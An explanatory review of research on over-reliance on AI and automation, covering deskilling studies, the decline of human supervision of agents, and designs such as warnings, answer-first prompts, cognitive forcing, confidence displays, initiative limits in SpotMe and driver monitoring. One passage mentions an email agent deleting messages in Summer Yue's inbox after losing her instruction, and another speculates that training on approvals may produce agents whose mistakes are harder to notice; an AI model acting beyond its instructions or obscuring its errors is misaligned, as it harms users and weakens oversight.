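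The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had started using AI to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

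A fall of six points is large for experienced doctors over a few months, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5 points. But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the patients examined without AI in the later period may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Even if exposure to AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but paid less attention when the tool was off, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The study was too short to show whether the effect lasted.

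In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), 52 software developers were randomly assigned to learn a programming library that was new to them, either with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. Because the assignment was random, the difference is good evidence that having the assistant reduced what people learned in that session.

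The study does not show that anyone lost a skill, because these developers were learning something for the first time. The quiz came straight after the task, so the gap might close or widen with more practice. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who had it write the code. But they chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning to begin with.

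*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows learners over years of practice in which they could delegate to AI, then measures how they perform without it. This comes closer to measuring lasting skill, although learners who choose to delegate may differ from those who don't. The paper also cites a study of design work by Hou and colleagues, in which AI made all users more creative when they used it to brainstorm, but helped only novices and slowed experts down when they used it to carry out the design.

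Measuring unaided skill is also getting harder. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has tried to compare how fast developers work with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers now decline to take part because they do not want to work without AI. The same refusals would affect a study of skill, since the people who depend most on AI may be the least willing to be tested without it.

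### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent requires knowing the work, paying sustained attention and understanding what the agent is doing at each moment. People keep these abilities by doing the work themselves. Approving an agent's actions gives them little practice, so they get worse at supervising the longer they do it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a system can do, the less prepared its operators are to step in.

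Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could in turn affect the agents, though they have not observed this. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train models on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce agents whose mistakes are harder to notice.

Their evidence for a general decline is uneven. It includes developers' accounts of losing concentration and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Someone doing less of a task would be expected to show less brain activity during it, so this finding does not show a lasting loss. The colonoscopy and programming studies measured how well people did or understood the work, not how well they caught a machine's errors.

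Results can also improve even as users get worse at supervising. Suppose an agent makes 20 errors a month and its user catches half, leaving 10. If a better agent makes five and the user, now out of practice, catches only one, four remain. The user is better off unless those four errors do more harm in total than the earlier 10 did.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The change may not be that fast for every kind of task, but it does mean that experience with last year's agent can be a poor guide to where this year's will fail.

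A stronger objection is that giving up a skill can be reasonable when a tool is reliable and available. Few people regret being slow at long division. Suppose a doctor used to find adenomas in 28% of examinations, and now finds them in 22% without AI and 32% with it. The doctor's patients are better off overall if the AI is available for more than 60% of examinations.

This argument holds only if people can tell how reliable the tool is without the skill they are giving up. A hospital can test the reliability of a detection tool by running a trial. It is much harder to test an agent that chooses how to measure a farm's productivity, because there is no count of errors and the main safeguard is an analyst who could have made the choice differently.

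One analyst can safely forget a method if a colleague still knows it, but if everyone in the organization makes the same reasonable choice, nobody will be able to tell when the agent gets it wrong. People who learn the job with an agent from the start may never acquire the skill, so they would need to be taught it before they could practice regularly without the agent, which is one of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose.

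## Designs that aim to keep reliance in line with reliability

Making people doubt everything a machine does easily reduces over-reliance, but they then also reject its help when it is right. A good design makes people more selective, so experimenters need to measure both the over-reliance rate and the under-reliance rate, though few do.

The simplest remedy is to warn people before they start. Earlier examples are discouraging, since a video of the cat-feeding robot failing had little effect after a week and Tesla's manual had more than 50 warnings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports more encouraging results from three experiments with 616 people. Most participants classified 60 tissue samples with advice from an AI, then another 25 alone. A message stressing that the AI could be wrong reduced the bias they picked up from it.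 But they saw only 85 samples, while the cat owners had three weeks of successful feeding to make them forget the warning.

### Showing what the machine has inferred

Someone using a robot arm knows which object they want but not which one the arm has inferred. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) tested whether revealing the inferred object helps. They kept the inference and blending rule of their Vision-Only Shared Autonomy system fixed and varied only what users saw or heard.

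| | Top guess only | Several guesses with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **On a screen** | A box around one object | Boxes around all the candidates, with percentages |
| **Spoken** | The object's name when the guess changes | Every object above 40%, with its percentage |

Twenty-five people used the arm to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling from a cluttered table. They also did both tasks with no display and with the joystick alone. With any of the four displays, the robot's guess was right more of the time and changed less often than with no display. The inference method was the same throughout, so the improvement came from how people steered. Presumably they pushed harder against a guess when they could see it was wrong.

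Showing more guesses brought no further improvement. For the shelves, 52% of participants liked the full visual display best. On the cluttered table only 16% did, and 48% preferred the single box. One person said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." Trust rose significantly only with the single box in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a 7-point scale.

The full display could still help when the real goal is missing from the machine's list, because the user would see a telephone with no box around it. This experiment could not show that because the researchers had trained the object detector on the objects in the tasks. They also did not measure whether people accepted wrong guesses.

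A display also changes what the user's input means. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024), Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues had 25 people online and 10 in person guide a robot arm to an object, with and without a display of the probability the robot assigned to each goal. People gave less input with the display. The researchers conclude that the display leads people to intervene more when the robot's guess is wrong and less when it is right, though the totals they report do not separate the two cases.

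They then changed the robot's model of the person to allow for the display. In the older version, the cost of a push for a given goal is

change in distance to the goal + size of the push

In the new version it is

change in distance to the goal + b × size of the push

where b is the probability the robot displays for that goal. Someone who can see that the robot already has the right goal has little reason to push, so a person who keeps pushing probably disagrees with the display. Suppose the robot displays 0.8 for the cup and 0.2 for the bowl, and the person pushes by one unit in a direction that brings the gripper equally closer to both. The older model learns nothing from this push. With β at 1, the new model lowers the probability of the cup to 0.69.

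When the person lets go of the joystick, the robot gradually takes more control. Twelve people tried the combined method on three kitchen tasks, such as fetching a drink. They gave significantly less input than with the older method and thought the robot predicted their goals better. But the method treats letting go as agreement. A user who is tired or has looked away also lets go, and the robot then takes more control without supervision. The drop in input may therefore reflect better coordination, more over-reliance, or both.

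### Letting people judge first

People who ask for advice may not have an opinion yet, and early advice can become the starting point for their own judgment. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested whether delaying the advice helps. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time.

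In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer alongside half of the pairs and could press a key to see it for the other half. They requested it for 27% of those pairs, and were more likely to follow advice they had asked for. But they made more mistakes when they didn't ask and the AI would have been right. Overall accuracy was about the same whether the answer was shown automatically or on request.

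In another experiment, 86 people compared pairs of faces, answering first and seeing the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 84% of the time (relative self-reliance). When the AI was right, they switched 59% of the time (relative AI reliance). Colombatto and colleagues' participants also answered first, but their relative self-reliance was only about 43%, so answering first does not guarantee that people will keep a right answer. The difference may be that comparing two faces gives people better grounds for confidence than guessing the populations of two countries, as Colombatto and colleagues' participants did.

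The percentages that Kokje and colleagues report work out as follows.

| Errors per 1,000 pairs | Advice shown with the photographs | Advice shown only after a conflicting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 19 |
| Rejected right advice | 56 | 40 |
| **Total** | **77** | **68** |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. Answering first more than halved how often people accepted wrong advice, but anyone who made the same mistake as the AI got no warning. On the pairs the AI got wrong, people therefore made more errors in total when they answered first (28 compared with 21). Kokje and colleagues point out that the design does better if these shared mistakes are excluded, but that also excludes the pairs that were hardest to judge.

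People still reject some good advice under this design, though less than when they see the advice with the photographs. In about 98 of every 1,000 pairs, a person's first answer conflicted with a correct answer from the AI, and in 40 of those cases the person rejected the AI's answer. Those who switched to the correct answer were no more confident than people who ended up wrong. The researchers suggest that this scepticism may still be worthwhile in high-risk settings such as passport control. But if an AI is far more accurate than the people it advises, rejecting its correct answers does more harm than accepting its few wrong ones.

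A similar delay might help with AI agents. In the farming trial, the agent usually gave its view first. An interface could ask the analyst to choose a measure of productivity before the agent argues for one, although the trial did not test this.

### Making people think

Answering first is an example of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people as they decide so that they think before accepting an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three versions, which made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. For each pictured meal, the 199 participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. The simulated AI explained every suggestion but identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

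| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Explanation alone | Explanation with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| People chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Across all the meals, they found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the meals, these figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy on those meals from about 72% to 67%. Forcing therefore made people more accurate when the AI was wrong but less accurate when it was right. In the face-matching experiment, answering first had the opposite effects.

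Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but their average trust and liking did not differ significantly from those of people who saw explanations alone. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly improved performance on the whole task, which included choosing the replacement, only for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

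Explanations alone may do little to reduce over-reliance because checking them takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of examining each one. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task, which fits the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile. The paper also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the AI's influence.

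An AI agent can show the user its plan before carrying it out, but people can accept a plan as uncritically as an answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind at least one step, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some had to do both, and the rest were asked to do neither.

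People prompted to consider assumptions accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than people prompted to consider changes, but not significantly fewer than people with no prompt. The researchers recommend the assumptions prompt. However, when they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of correct feedback with this prompt were less than half of those with no prompt. Because the two analyses give opposite results, it is unclear whether the prompt is better than no prompt. Participants rated the combined prompts as the most helpful, although those did not detectably reduce over-reliance.

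Designers can also make an agent's choices easier to change. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which users could more easily check and steer the results of a data analysis when it was divided into goals and assumptions they could edit. In the farming trial, a list of goals and assumptions might have shown the analysts that they were choosing between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost.

### How sure the machine is, and of what

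A machine could also tell people when to be careful by stating its confidence. This works only if its confidence is calibrated, so that it is right 90% of the time when it states 90%. Suppose a robot arm gives the cup a probability of 95% but is right only 80% of the time in such cases. Using the earlier values for the ask-or-act rule, it calculates that acting is worth 8.5 and fetches the cup. At 80% accuracy, acting is worth only 4, which is less than the 7 for asking.

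Overconfidence is common in language models. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of getting agents to state their confidence, and all three overstated the agents' actual success rates. The researchers think an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it. The figures were still useful for ranking, so a designer could record how often the agent succeeds at each stated confidence level and display that rate instead. Wording can also mislead people. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites findings that models answering in English are less accurate when they sound certain.

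A confidence figure can be calibrated without helping people decide what to check. The machine in the earlier checking example made errors in about 1% of tasks, so it would be calibrated if it displayed 99% every time. To help people choose, it would have to display 99.5% for routine tasks and 90% for unusual ones.

Showing a model's uncertainty can help only if people use that information. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared a baseline with three displays that showed a language model's uncertainty at different levels of detail. Participants' average confidence in the model's answers was between 3.4 and 3.7 out of 5 in all four conditions, with no significant differences.

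In the face-matching experiments, similarity scores did not improve accuracy. Such scores are easy to misread as confidence. The AI classified any pair scoring above 60% as a match, so a score of 61% meant the pair was barely a match, and a score of 10% meant a clear mismatch.

For a machine that infers goals, there is also the question of what the confidence is about. The probability that the arm delivers what the person wants is

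P(right goal) × P(success, given the right goal)

If the arm is 95% sure that the person wants the cup and picks up cups successfully 70% of the time, it has about a 67% chance of picking up what the person wants. The percentages in Belsare's and Hoegerman's displays covered only how sure the system was about what the person wanted. A user who sees "95%" and looks away would miss a failure about one time in three.

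If the machine has low confidence about the user's goal, it can ask, but asking won't help if it has low confidence in its grip. The user then needs to watch or take over, as in the system that hands over control just before contact. Even when its confidence in both is high, the machine still needs permission to act, as in Emily's case.

### Limiting initiative

Designers can also limit what a machine does before anyone has to judge whether it was right. Khan, Ali and Huang (*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, 2026) built SpotMe, a browser extension that monitors someone exploring a data dashboard. Every 15 seconds, it processes the last 30 seconds of screenshots, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity, then stays silent, asks whether the person wants help, or helps.

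Users control what SpotMe may perceive separately from how much initiative it may take. They can let it help directly, restrict it to asking, or keep it silent unless they ask for something. They can also switch off particular kinds of help, such as interpreting the data. A log records the reasons for its decisions, including decisions to stay silent.

Sixteen people used SpotMe for about 90 minutes and then chose the settings they would want on their own computers. Seven let it help directly, four restricted it to asking, two kept it silent, and three said it would depend. Nine left all of its sensing on, but four of those nine did not let it help without asking. One wanted to explore alone first while SpotMe followed closely enough to identify what help was needed. People could not have combined full sensing with restricted help if there had been only a single setting for how proactive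 the assistant should be. Similarly, an email agent may need to read a whole inbox to make good suggestions, but that does not mean it may delete anything.

One participant thought that responding to every offer in the middle setting could become "tedious and annoying". Two others said they would allow direct help with unfamiliar material and restrict SpotMe to asking once they felt confident. Their preference is understandable, but it would give SpotMe the most freedom when users are least able to notice its mistakes.

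Several people had mistaken SpotMe's silence for a delay, and the log corrected this. But five people could see what SpotMe had sensed and still didn't understand how it made its inferences, such as how mouse movements had led it to infer confusion. Some also adapted to being watched, including one who highlighted text on purpose because "I know it looks for my clicks". Khan and colleagues did not measure over-reliance, and a choice made after one session on the researchers' computer may not last.

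SpotMe enforces its limits in software, so they hold even if the model loses track of them. The software removes any sensing the user has switched off before the model receives its input, and separately checks the model's decision against the user's limit. A separate check like this could have blocked the deletions in Summer Yue's inbox even after the agent lost her instruction.

Limits like these can also reduce the number of approvals. If an agent takes 200 actions and must ask only before the ten that are hard to undo, the user gets ten requests instead of 200. The user can then give each request more attention, though someone still has to identify correctly which actions are hard to undo.

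### Monitoring the person

A machine can try to detect when people stop paying attention. Driver monitoring does this using the methods of intent inference. Some cars measure force on the steering wheel, and others use a camera to follow the driver's head and eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives a reminder, then stronger warnings, and may finally slow down.

A nudge of the wheel is evidence of attention only if distracted drivers are less likely to give one. Suppose attentive drivers nudge the wheel early enough to prevent a warning 90% of the time, and distracted drivers do so 30% of the time. A nudge then triples the odds that the driver is attentive. If distracted drivers learn to do it 90% of the time too, a nudge no longer changes those odds.

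The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, found drivers adapting in this way. Its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, according to Fast Company Middle East, or about one every three miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, which mostly prevented stronger warnings. Many quickly learned the timing of the reminders.

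In IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology*, the study's lead author, Alexandra Mueller, says that escalating reminders are very effective at changing drivers' behavior, but that better safeguards are needed to make sure drivers also pay more attention. An eye-tracking camera is harder to fool with a nudge of the steering wheel, but a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

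In a second study, 29 volunteers drove Volvos for a month. They were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using the car's partial automation than when driving without it. Some became more distracted as they got used to the system, while one group was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start. The groups had different versions of the software, but IIHS researchers could not say whether that explained the differences.

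Drivers seem to tolerate reminders well. Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* reports that in an IIHS survey of frequent users, some found them annoying but the vast majority found them helpful. However, drivers who dislike reminders may be able to avoid them. CarExpert reports that after Tesla's recall of two million cars, the regulator found that some of the new safeguards were optional and that drivers could reverse them, so the drivers who most needed the safeguards could go without them.

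Designers can also make it easier to step in. Some cars leave the automation on when the driver adjusts the steering, while others switch it off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners. Those whose cars allowed shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Mueller suggests that drivers may hesitate to steer if they then have to switch the system back on. But owners chose their own cars, and they may act differently on the road than they say they would.

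Researchers are starting to look for similar signs in people who use chatbots. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) links five behaviour patterns to over-reliance as a first step toward detecting it during a conversation. If a chatbot required people to scroll through an answer before accepting it, they might learn to scroll without reading, just as drivers learned to nudge the wheel.
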